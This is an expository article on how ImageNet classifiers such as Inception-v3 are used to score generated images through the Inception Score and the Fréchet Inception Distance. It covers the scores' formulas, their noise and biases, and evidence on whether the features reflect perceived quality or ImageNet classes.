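# ImageNet classifiers as judges of generated images, and how the mix of classes biases the scores

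## How an image classifier is used to score generated images

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures resembling a given collection of photographs. For nearly a decade, researchers have mostly compared generators by one number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Computing it requires an image classifier, a program built to name the main object in a photograph. The classifier turns each generated picture and each real one into a list of 2,048 numbers. The FID measures how far the lists for the generated pictures, taken together, are from those for the real ones, so a lower score is better.

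This practice assumes that those 2,048 numbers capture what people mean by a good picture. But the classifier learned to compute them in order to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so they may mostly reflect which categories are present. If so, a change in a generator's class mix, the share of its pictures in each category, could raise or lower its score even if the pictures looked no better or worse.

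People can judge generated images instead of a classifier, but this also has problems. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016, *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*) hired annotators online to tell real pictures from generated ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the annotators got 78.7% right, while the researchers got more than 95%. Results also varied with the design of the task and the annotators' motivation, and the annotators became much harsher after receiving feedback on their mistakes. Another option is to measure how probable a model makes the real data. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017, *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*) decided against this measure because it depends heavily on assumptions about noise and single samples can dominate it.

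### ImageNet-1k and Inception-v3

ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, or classes. Many classes are animals, including several kinds of cat, and others are objects such as "seat belt", "oboe", "washbasin", "bow tie" and "mortarboard". Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that there is no class for "person" or "face". A classifier trained only on these classes must still assign probabilities that add up to 1 when it is shown a portrait, so it favors whatever fits best, typically an accessory. The dataset also includes 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers keep out of training and use for testing.

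Nearly all of these scores use Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in 2015. It takes a picture at 299×299 pixels and passes it through layers that detect visual patterns. Near the end, these layers produce 2,048 grids of 8×8 numbers, where each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at 64 places in the picture. The network then averages each grid to get 2,048 numbers, called the pre-logits, which record how much of each pattern the picture contains but not where it appears.

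One more layer separates the pre-logits from a classification. It multiplies them by a table of weights and adds constants, which yields one number per class, the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_K$ into class probabilities:

$$p(y=j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(l_k)}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $K$ is the number of classes. For example, with three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%.

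The classifier serves as a feature extractor, turning each image into a list of numbers, called features, that researchers use to compare images. The older of the two main scores, the Inception Score, uses the class probabilities that Inception-v3 outputs, while FID uses the pre-logits one layer earlier.

### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score (IS) as a substitute for human annotators. They reasoned that a picture of a recognisable object should make the classifier put most of its probability on few classes, and that a good generator should produce many different kinds of picture. The score combines the two requirements:

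$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

The term $p(y \mid x)$ stands for the class probabilities of one picture, and $p(y)$ for the average of those probabilities over all the generated pictures. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the first departs from the second:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y_k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y_k \mid x)}{p(y_k)}$$

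The formula averages this quantity over all pictures and takes the exponential.

The score is in effect a count of classes. Suppose a generator makes one breed of dog half the time and one breed of cat the other half, and the classifier is certain about every picture. Then $p(y)$ is 50% for each class, each picture contributes a divergence of log 2, and the score is 2. A generator that made only flawless pictures of a single breed would score 1, the lowest possible value. If the classifier were certain about every picture and the pictures were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, the score would be 1,000. Real ImageNet photographs score only about 232, because the classifier often spreads its probabilities over several classes.

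Because part of the score measures variety, Salimans and colleagues advise computing it on a large sample, such as 50,000 pictures. The score does not measure variety within a class, so a generator that had memorised one perfect picture per class and kept repeating those thousand pictures would also score 1,000. Heusel and colleagues objected that the formula uses no real images, so a high score cannot show that the generated pictures resemble the ones the generator was supposed to imitate.

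### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID, the remedy Heusel and colleagues proposed, relies on the fact that two probability distributions are the same exactly when every function in a sufficiently rich set has the same average under both. They chose polynomials of the pre-logits as the functions and, "for practical reasons", kept only those of degree one and two, which amounts to comparing means and covariances. They treated each set of features as a Gaussian (the bell curve, here in 2,048 dimensions) because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond a given mean and covariance. They then compared the two Gaussians using the Fréchet distance, also known as the Wasserstein-2 distance. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

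In practice the computation goes like this:

1. The generator produces 50,000 pictures.
2. Inception-v3 turns each picture into its 2,048 pre-logits, which gives a table of 50,000 rows and 2,048 columns.
3. Averaging each column gives the mean $\mu_g$, a list of 2,048 numbers. Working out how each pair of columns varies together gives the covariance $\Sigma_g$, a square table with about 2.1 million distinct entries.
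4. The same procedure on real images gives $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$. Heusel and colleagues used every image in the training set. Since these reference values never change, one computation serves for all later comparisons.
5. A formula reduces the two means and two covariances to a single number:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

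The first term is the squared distance between the two means. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a table, and the second term is zero when the two covariances agree. (Strictly, the formula gives the square of the Fréchet distance, and researchers report it without taking the root.)

The second term is easier to understand with one feature instead of 2,048, because the formula then reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature averages 0.40 on real pictures with a standard deviation of 0.30, and 0.45 on generated ones with a standard deviation of 0.25, each term equals 0.0025 and the distance is 0.005. The full version makes the same comparison in 2,048 dimensions and also accounts for features that rise and fall together.

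FID therefore scores a set of pictures, not individual pictures. It compares only the mean and covariance of the pre-logits, so two very different sets that shared both would have an FID of 0. Like IS, FID depends on how many pictures fall into each class, because the mean and covariance are computed over the whole set.

Papers often report the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), precision and recall alongside the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). KID uses the same pre-logits as FID but doesn't fit Gaussians to them. It uses a kernel, a function that rates how similar two pictures' features are, to compare the similarity within each set with the similarity between the two sets. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose features fall within the immediate neighbourhood of some real picture's features, and recall is the share of real pictures whose features fall within the neighbourhood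 of some generated picture's features.

The FID formula works with any feature extractor, not only Inception-v3, and each extractor gives its own Fréchet distance (FD). The main alternatives to ImageNet classifiers are networks trained without labels, such as DINOv2, and networks trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. The distances computed with these two networks are called FD-DINOv2 and FD-CLIP.

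### Good and bad values

Image generators are now usually compared on how well they generate ImageNet pictures at 256×256 pixels. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) drew 50,000 new pictures from each of the leading published generators and scored them all with the same software.

| Pictures scored | FID (lower is better) | IS (higher is better) |
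|---|---|---|
| JiT-L, forced to finish in one step | 291.59 | 2.0 |
| JiT-L, in its normal 50 steps | 2.59 | 288.5 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 256.7 |
| 50,000 real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232.2 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 261.0 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 281.9 |

The first two rows come from one network, JiT-L, which turns random noise into a picture over 50 steps. With only one step it produces nothing sensible, so an FID near 300 means total failure. For values in between, *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) shows the same scenes from versions of one generator, and the pictures improve as its FID falls from 43 to 3.6. Values around or below 1.5 are now common among new generators. The lowest come from generators trained to improve the score itself. Yang and colleagues reached 0.72 that way in April 2026, which was still the lowest entry in the comparison published that August in *AdvFD*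 (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

Real photographs do not score 0 because the reference mean and covariance come from the training photographs, and the validation photographs are a different sample whose mean and covariance differ slightly. Several generators score below the validation photographs' 1.68. Their pictures match the training set's mean and covariance more closely than the validation photographs do, yet Yang and colleagues note that people can still clearly tell such pictures from real ones. Real photographs also have a lower IS than every working generator in the table.

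These scores can be compared only when they come from the same dataset and the same extractor. In tests by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, StyleGAN2, an older generator that researchers usually train on a single subject, scores 5.30 on human faces and 8.25 on cats, but this does not mean that its faces are better than its cats. Distances from different extractors can't be compared either, because their raw values can differ by orders of magnitude.

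### How noisy the number is

The FIDs of published generators often differ by a tenth of a point or less, so it matters how much FID changes when the generator has not improved. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored one trained StyleGAN2 for faces and one for cats under several conditions, ten times each. The averages were as follows.

| Real + generated pictures | Copy of Inception-v3 | FID, faces | FID, cats |
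|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 + 5,000 | TensorFlow | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | TensorFlow | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 + 50,000 | TensorFlow | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| all real + 50,000 | TensorFlow | 5.14 | 7.83 |
| 50,000 + 50,000 | PyTorch | 3.69 | 6.64 |

With 5,000 pictures on each side, the face generator's FID is more than twice what it is with 50,000. The cause is bias rather than chance, since the ten repeats vary by only 0.04. A mean and a covariance estimated from a small sample are both slightly off, and on average these errors raise the FID, so even two samples from the same source score above 0. The covariance is harder to estimate than the mean, because a reliable 2,048×2,048 table takes far more than 2,048 pictures, as Yang and colleagues observe. Using the same sample size for every generator helps but does not remove the problem. Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth proved in 2020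 that the size of the bias depends on the generator, so it does not simply cancel when one compares two of them.

The last row of the table shows the effect of the software. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common programming frameworks for neural networks, each supply an Inception-v3 with the same design but different weights. Swapping one for the other lowers the FID by 1.61 points on both faces and cats. That is a drop of about 30% for faces and 20% for cats, larger than most reported advances. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that only the official TensorFlow copy gives comparable results. The resizing to 299×299 pixels also matters, because common image libraries introduce jagged artefacts when they shrink a picture. Gaurav Parmar and colleagues showed in 2022 that these artefacts alone shift the FID noticeably.

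Sample size and software are at least under the researcher's control. Chance is harder to deal with. Dufour and colleagues trained a generator called SiT-B/2 on ImageNet 25 times with an identical recipe, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights, the order in which it receives the training pictures, and the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step. Each of the 25 networks then generated ten separate sets of 50,000 pictures, for 250 FIDs in all. They averaged about 34.7 and ran from 33.59 to 35.69. (The values are high because the researchers had switched off guidance, a technique that pushes each picture harder towards the requested class. With guidance tuned, the average was 7.42.)

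The FID had a standard deviation of 0.137 when new images were generated from the same network and 0.438, or 3.2 times as much, when the network was retrained. The usual error bar reflects only the first source of variation, so it misses most of the total. When Dufour and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, the noise added during training reproduced 77% of the full spread, the starting weights 67% and the order of the training images 51%. The effects overlap, so the shares do not add up to 100%. As a control, they retrained with every seed fixed, leaving only tiny rounding differences between runs on several graphics processors. The weights still differed by about 5–6%, but the FID hardly changed.

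Bigger models and longer training did little to reduce the variation in FID between retrained copies of a model. Across four sizes of SiT and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation between copies stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the best seed reached in one million steps an FID that the worst seed needed two million to reach. If a paper reports a halving of training time from a single training run, the seed could account for the whole difference.

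Dufour and colleagues advise in their abstract that readers treat any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. This threshold is lenient because 1.3% is one standard deviation for a single training run. When two generators are each trained once, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times larger, about 1.8%, so the gap would have to reach about 3.6% to meet the conventional 95% standard. In their list of advice, they instead give a threshold of about 2%, and in another passage they say that gaps below 3–4% need repeated training runs before anyone reports them as real. The 3–4% threshold best matches the calculation above.

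The paper also gives a 95% interval of about $\pm\,0.0254\,F/\sqrt{N}$ for an average FID of $F$ over $N$ training runs. For a single run with an FID of 15, the interval is ±0.38, while published methods routinely differ by only 0.1. The paper says that 25 runs are needed to bring the interval below ±0.1, but by its own formula 15 are enough. Few groups can afford even 15 runs.

These thresholds support some of the rankings in Yang and colleagues' ImageNet results but not others. RAE-XL has an FID of 1.16 and REPA-E has 1.17, a gap of under 1%, which is too small to show which is better. BAR-L, at 1.01, is 13% below RAE-XL, a difference well above the noise. However, Dufour and colleagues measured a single family of generators, and the spreads quoted here come from models with average FIDs of 7 and above, so applying the same percentages to FIDs near 1, or to StyleGAN2 on faces, is an extrapolation.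 Tuning guidance separately for every seed cut the relative spread from 1.26% to 0.67%, but it also changed which of the 25 networks came out best.

Many experiments on FID itself select some of the images from one trained generator and compute the score again, without retraining. Random variation from training then affects both scores equally, and the remaining noise comes mainly from which images are sampled. This noise is about 0.4% for SiT-B/2 and 0.8% for StyleGAN2 on faces (0.04 points out of 5.30), so chance is unlikely to explain a change of even 5% in such an experiment.

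## The case that ImageNet features track image quality

FID can only be as good as the 2,048 pre-logit values it compares. Heusel and colleagues chose these values because they wanted "vision-relevant features", and they tested the finished score instead of defending the choice. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, critics of FID, point out that a lower FID means better-looking pictures only if distances between features match differences that people can see (the perceptual-feature assumption).

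Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is hard enough that a network has to pick up edges, textures such as fur and fabric, parts such as ears and wheels, and the shapes these parts form together. People rely on much the same things when they look at a picture. So if a generator smears the fur or puts a leg in the wrong place, the features should change, and over 50,000 pictures the changes should add up to a higher FID.

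Salimans and colleagues came to this view while training generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while another, the generator, learns to make that harder. They were surprised to find that human annotators judged the generator's pictures to be better when the discriminator was also trained to name the object in each picture. Their explanation was that human vision is strongly attuned to features that help identify an object and less sensitive to local detail that does not. A network trained to name objects would then emphasise the same features as people do.

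In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) suggest that the human sense of similarity is a consequence of having a visual system that is good at predicting important structure in the world, rather than a special faculty. Any network that is good at demanding visual tasks should therefore represent similarity in much the same way, a view they sum up as "a good feature is a good feature". They point to findings that such networks also predict the activity of nerve cells in the visual cortex of macaques.

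This argument is incomplete, because training rewards a classifier only for separating the classes. The classifier incurs no penalty for giving a spaniel with a smeared ear the same features as an intact one, so how strongly visible damage affects the features is an empirical question.

### Poor generators and damaged photographs

The earliest evidence concerns the Inception Score. Salimans and colleagues asked annotators to tell generated images from real CIFAR-10 images, and the annotators were right 78.7% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers kept only the 1% of generated images with the best Inception Scores. Guessing would give 50%. People therefore mistook the high-scoring images for real ones more often.

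That is a modest difference between the average and best pictures from one generator. CIFAR-10 also suits an ImageNet classifier, since most of its ten classes (cats, frogs, trucks and so on) have close counterparts in ImageNet. The researchers reported that the score matched their own impressions when they removed parts of their training method one at a time, and that real photographs scored highest. Yang and colleagues' measurements show that real photographs no longer score highest on ImageNet.

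Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging real pictures. They computed the reference mean and covariance from all of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, then scored 50,000 of the same photographs after each of six disturbances.

| Disturbance | Levels |
|---|---|
| Random noise blended into the picture | 0, 25, 50, 75% |
| Blur (width of the smoothing kernel) | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Five black rectangles, sized relative to the picture | 0, 25, 50, 75% |
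| Swirl around the centre (strength) | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Pixels flipped to black or white | 0, 10, 20, 30% |
| Faces replaced by ImageNet photographs | 0, 25, 50, 75% |

FID rose at every step for all six. The Inception Score, which the researchers had converted into a distance so that it should also rise, fluctuated, stayed flat or fell. This counted in FID's favour, because a score is of little use if it doesn't detect a face dissolving into noise, and the Inception Score, the existing standard, had failed to do so.

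But these tests are easy, because anyone could rank the pictures. Heusel and colleagues describe FID as consistent with human judgment, though they used no human raters and assumed, reasonably, that more noise looks worse. The tests don't show whether FID orders two good generators correctly, or whether it compares a blurred face with a swirled one as a person would.

The last row of the table differs from the other five because the ImageNet pictures mixed in among the faces are undamaged photographs. FID rises there because the subject changes. A score that measures resemblance to a set of faces should rise in that case, so the increase isn't evidence that FID tracks how good the pictures look.

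*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017), a large comparison of GANs at Google, also tests how FID responds to missing classes. The researchers split a set of real pictures in two and used one part as the reference. From the other part they kept only the first of the ten classes, then the first two, and so on up to all ten, drawing 50 random samples for each number of classes. FID was very sensitive to the missing classes, even though every picture was real. Lucic and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one for their purpose, because GANs often leave out whole parts of the data, and a generator that produces only one of ten kinds of object is a bad model of that data. But it also means that a low FID reflects at least two things, how the pictures look and what they are of, and these tests can't show how much each contributes.

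### Human judgments of similarity

The best evidence for the assumption comes from Zhang and colleagues. They showed online workers a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The workers made 484,000 choices, taking about three seconds per choice. The 425 kinds of distortion included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the artefacts that neural networks produce. A separate part of the data used the output of real programs for sharpening, colouring and interpolating pictures.

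The researchers then checked whether distances between network features predicted these choices. For an original $x$ and a distorted version $x_0$, the basic distance is

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $l$ runs over several layers of the network, and $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the list of features at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, scaled to length 1. The formula compares the two patches position by position, averages over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions in a layer, and adds up the layers. The network "chooses" whichever version has the smaller distance. If four of five people preferred that version, it gets 80% credit. (The name LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, belongs to versions that the researchers also trained on the human choices.)

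| What makes the choice | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Four older measures, including raw pixel difference | 61.4–63.8% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| Four networks trained without labels | 67.2–68.4% |
| ImageNet classifiers: VGG, SqueezeNet, AlexNet | 67.0–68.9% |
| LPIPS versions | 69.2–70.2% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

People agree with each other only 73.9% of the time, so that is the realistic ceiling. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, closes about half the gap between the best older measure and that ceiling, without being trained on human judgments. The network with random weights does barely better than the older measures, so the gain comes from training, not the network's structure. Among AlexNet-type networks trained on different tasks, those whose features worked better for classifying objects also tended to match people's judgments better (a correlation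 of 0.64).

This strongly supports the idea that visual training produces perceptual features, but it gives less reason to use an ImageNet classifier in particular, because networks trained without labels did about as well.

Zhang and colleagues' measure also differs considerably from FID. It uses several layers of each network and keeps track of where each feature occurs, while FID uses only the pre-logits, which record no positions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues put the size of the known perceptual feature spaces at about 6 million numbers per picture, against FID's 2,048. Computing FID on the larger set would require a covariance matrix with about 18 trillion distinct entries, and they see no way to compare such statistics from a finite number of pictures. They suspect that matching human perception may take too many features for this kind of comparison, and that a set small enough to compare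 may have lost the perceptual content.

Averaging features over all positions, as FID does, does not by itself destroy their perceptual content, which weakens part of this objection. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, ran the same human test with features averaged this way, and agreement with people improved slightly. For a six-layer network called ResNet-6, agreement rose from 69.1% to 69.7%. A version that they had stopped training early reached 70.2%, equal to the best LPIPS result.

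Kumar and colleagues' measure still differs from FID in two ways. First, it averages at four depths of the network and combines the results. When they tried each depth alone, the third matched people's judgments best, ahead of the last. Second, it averages over 64-pixel patches, which loses much less of the layout than averaging over a whole portrait, where it matters a lot whether the eye is above the nose.

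Kumar and colleagues' main finding is that more accurate ImageNet classifiers agree better with people only up to a point, after which they agree less. They trained 722 networks on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, varying the depth, width, training time and other settings, and ran the human test on each. The networks that agreed best with people classified only 20–40% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-18, with an accuracy of 52.0%, agreed with people 68.5% of the time, while EfficientNet-B5, with an accuracy of 66.3%, agreed 67.2% of the time. Beyond the peak, the correlation between accuracy and agreement across standard networks was −0.84. This is awkward for the assumption that learning to classify is what makes features match human perception, because better classifiers should then have better features.

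The same thing happened within single training runs. ResNet-50 reached 69.7% agreement after a few passes through the training photographs, then fell to 68.2% as its accuracy kept rising.

Kumar and colleagues tried several explanations and found none sufficient. To test one of them, they retrained ResNet-6 and the much deeper ResNet-200 on random subsets of 50 to 900 classes. With fewer classes, the deeper network's disadvantage shrank but never disappeared. This is tentative evidence that fine distinctions between many classes reduce the features' perceptual value somewhat, contrary to the argument from 1,000 classes.

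I would not read too much into the size of these effects.

 

Every network that Kumar and colleagues trained still scored between 65.0% and 69.7%, above all the older measures, so even a very accurate classifier keeps most of its advantage over them. They did not include Inception-v3, but it is a fully trained, accurate classifier, so it lies past the peak if the pattern carries over. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether deep features are needed at all to match human judgments.

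### Changing the classifier

Lucic and colleagues tested whether FID's rankings of generators reflect quirks of Inception-v3. For GANs trained on CelebA faces, they computed the Fréchet distance again with 4,096 features from VGG, a classifier with a quite different design, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order, and they took this as encouragement to stay with Inception-v3.

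VGG, however, learned from the same photographs and the same 1,000 labels. Two networks trained on the same task can share blind spots that comparing them will not reveal. Lucic and colleagues listed as a limitation that FID's stability under "a more radical change of the encoding" remained to be examined, for example with a network trained on a different task. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues later made that change, and concluded from their tests with FD-CLIP that the stable ranking probably holds only among ImageNet classifiers.

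The correlation also depends on the range of scores. Lucic and colleagues computed it over all generators with an FID below 200, and the best type of GAN in their study averaged 30.0 on CelebA. Most pairs of generators are easy to rank over a range that wide. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the two measures could often disagree on how to rank generators with close scores, which are the ones new papers usually compare.

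### Medical images

Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, found that evaluating generated medical scans with a feature extractor trained on medical images gave worse results than using ImageNet features. Medical training had seemed likely to help, since none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is an X-ray or an MRI scan.

The researchers trained 16 StyleGAN2 generators, four on each of four collections: chest X-rays, liver CT scans, brain MRI and heart MRI. Within each collection, three generators used different methods of altering the training images to make up for a limited supply (ADA, APA and DiffAugment), and the fourth used none. The researchers then computed Fréchet distances with eleven feature extractors, seven trained on ImageNet and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million annotated medical scans. Five specialists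 with medical degrees looked at 20 images per generator, half of them real, and judged whether each was real and how realistic it looked. Three radiologists also ranked the four chest X-ray generators.

On chest X-rays, all seven ImageNet extractors ranked the generators in the same order as the radiologists did. The RadImageNet version of Inception-v3 ranked the generator trained without any alterations first, although a thoracic radiologist had criticised its images for obviously distorted anatomy. On liver scans, every human measure ranked DiffAugment first, while three of the four RadImageNet extractors ranked it last. RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans, so a lack of similar training images does not explain the disagreement.

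The case for ImageNet features in this study is less tidy than its summary suggests:

- The paper describes one ImageNet extractor, SwAV, as significantly correlated with the experts' ratings. The correlation is 0.475 with a p-value of 0.064, which misses the paper's own threshold of 0.05.
- SwAV learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. The extractor that the paper singles out is therefore not an ImageNet classifier.
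- The five specialists did not share the radiologists' order on chest X-rays. Their realism ratings put ADA last, where the radiologists and all seven ImageNet extractors had it second.
- On liver scans, the specialists took 10% of the APA generator's images for real, against 20% without alterations, yet all seven ImageNet extractors scored APA as the better of the two. With five people and ten generated images each, that is a difference of 5 judgments out of 50, so it could be chance.
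- On brain MRI, where training had gone wrong, neither the people nor the extractors ranked the generators consistently.

The comparison between the two groups of extractors still holds. Training on images from the relevant field did not make the features better at measuring image quality, and broad training on everyday photographs worked surprisingly well.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, tested whether generators of retinal images with better scores produce more useful training data. They used the generator from each of ten stages of one StyleGAN3 training run, with FIDs from 176 down to 17, to make extra images of eyes with glaucoma, which were scarce in the real data. They then trained two classifiers on the enlarged datasets and measured how well the classifiers detected glaucoma in real patients.

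In Wu and colleagues' results, the generator with the worse FID gave the better classifier in roughly 38 of the 45 possible pairs. They report a value of 0.69 for Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. The ideal value was −1, because lower FID is better and higher detection is better. For 14 versions of two diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps, they found no significant relation in either direction.

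This is compatible with the findings of Woodland and colleagues, who measured how realistic images looked to doctors. An image can look realistic but add nothing useful for training a classifier, for instance because it resembles easy cases already in the data. Wu and colleagues mention reduced variety and missing hard cases only as possible reasons. Their test sets, with 654 glaucoma images in one experiment and 50 scans in the other, were also far too small for a reliable FID.

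ImageNet labels don't explain FID's failure in the study either, because scores based on CLIP, DINOv2 and RETFound (a network trained on retinal images) did no better. All seven scores in the study failed, and they mostly agreed with one another.

Other medical studies have found similar mismatches. The *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (2024) ranked the nine qualifying generators by medically relevant image statistics, and this ranking did not match their ranking by FID. In *Metrics that Matter* (2025), Deo, Jia and colleagues altered brain scans in small but clinically important ways, such as distorting the boundary of a tumour, and found that nearly all the common scores, including FID, hardly changed. A tumour boundary takes up little of the picture, and FID averages each feature over the whole image.

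### Uses of FID that its critics accept

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. They write that large values indicate failed training quite reliably, which fits the disturbance tests, and that FID is highly dependable for monitoring the convergence of a single training run. They also accept it for tuning a single generator, because when a change in settings improves FID, the images generally seem to improve too, even when the scores are already good. They base this partly on private conversations with people who have trained more than 10,000 generative models, so it is experienced opinion and not a published experiment. The improvement in FID also has to exceed the variation between random seeds that Dufour and colleagues measured.

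All these uses compare a generator with itself or a closely related one, so whatever the features miss or exaggerate is likely to affect both scores in much the same way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' warning applies to generators that differ enough in architecture or training that one can match the ImageNet classes in the real data more closely, for reasons unrelated to how its images look.

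## The case that the features mainly record ImageNet classes

To support their warning, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues doubt that the 2,048 numbers in the pre-logits can hold enough detail, and they give three reasons to think that these numbers reflect classes more than appearance. Training favors only features that help the network sort photographs. The pre-logits are one step away from the class scores. And ImageNet classifiers seem to rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely more on shape. The researchers then mapped which parts of a picture affect FID, and in portraits those parts were mostly outside the face.

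Later work has weakened the claim about texture and complicated the one about class scores. The maps have held up better.

### One step from the class scores

The last layer of Inception-v3 computes the logits as $l = Wf + b$, where $f$ is the pre-logits, $W$ is the weights, with one row per class, and $b$ is the constants. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that because this map is affine, meaning that it only multiplies and adds, the features "correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes".

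The affine map from pre-logits to logits proves that the features contain the class scores, but not that they contain little else. Inception-v3 computes 1,008 logits (slightly more than there are classes) from 2,048 pre-logits, so at least 1,040 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on any logit. Suppose there were only two pre-logits and one logit, equal to their sum. Pictures with pre-logits (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both get a logit of 4, but a distance computed on the pre-logits would still separate them. FID likewise counts differences in all 2,048 directions, including those that don't affect the logits.

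Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on both the pre-logits and the logits for snapshots of StyleGAN2 taken during training. The two scores correlated almost perfectly. The researchers call this a guiding experiment and caution that the result may not hold for other types of generator. The test is also easy to pass, because a generator improves a great deal during training and almost any sensible score would fall along with FID. Their resampling experiments give better support. Picking generated images whose logits matched those of real images lowered the ordinary FID nearly as much as matching the pre-logits did.

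Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into parts to see where it comes from. If the cheapest way of moving one Gaussian onto the other takes a point $x$ to $T(x)$, the part of the distance along a direction $w$ is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top (x - T(x)))^2\big]$$

and the parts along 2,048 perpendicular directions add up to the whole FID. Lee and Kim compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns written descriptions into images, with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24.0% of it.

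To find out what that direction meant, Lee and Kim used CLIP to rank the COCO photographs on 24 pairs of opposite descriptions. The pair contrasting a single clean subject with a cluttered scene fit best by far, and Stable Diffusion's pictures were the simpler ones. The second direction, which accounted for 3.8% of the FID, mixed brightness, weather and similar things. The third, which accounted for 2.5%, matched none of the descriptions. They turned to the rows of $W$ only for this third direction, and found a loose cluster of foods including Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito.

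This fits poorly with the idea that FID mainly compares classes, at least for text-to-image generators. The main direction also made up 14.0% of the distance in features from DINOv2, which learned without labels. However, Lee and Kim report the fit to class rows only for the third direction, so the main one may partly match some classes too. They also didn't name the directions that make up nearly 70% of the FID.

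Their result doesn't show that FID measures quality either. Giving Stable Diffusion more steps per picture raised its ImageReward, a score trained to predict human preferences, but worsened its FID. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the direction from clutter to simplicity.

### Texture, shape and position

The claim about texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a style-transfer program to give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four ImageNet classifiers sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the forerunner of Inception-v3.

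One likely reason for the preference for texture is that small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9×9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The same design can learn to prefer either texture or shape, depending on the training pictures.

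Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* without repainting any images. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, which often cut off the outline of the object. With larger crops, added noise, blur and colour changes, and longer training, ResNet-50 classified images by shape 62.2% of the time.

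They also tested whether the labels caused the preference for texture, since telling dog breeds apart might force a network to rely on fur. Networks trained on the same photographs without labels still chose texture more often than shape. The best ResNet-50 trained without labels chose shape 37.0% of the time, compared with 40.4% for one trained with labels on images altered in the same way. A preference for texture is therefore poor evidence that a network's features record classes.

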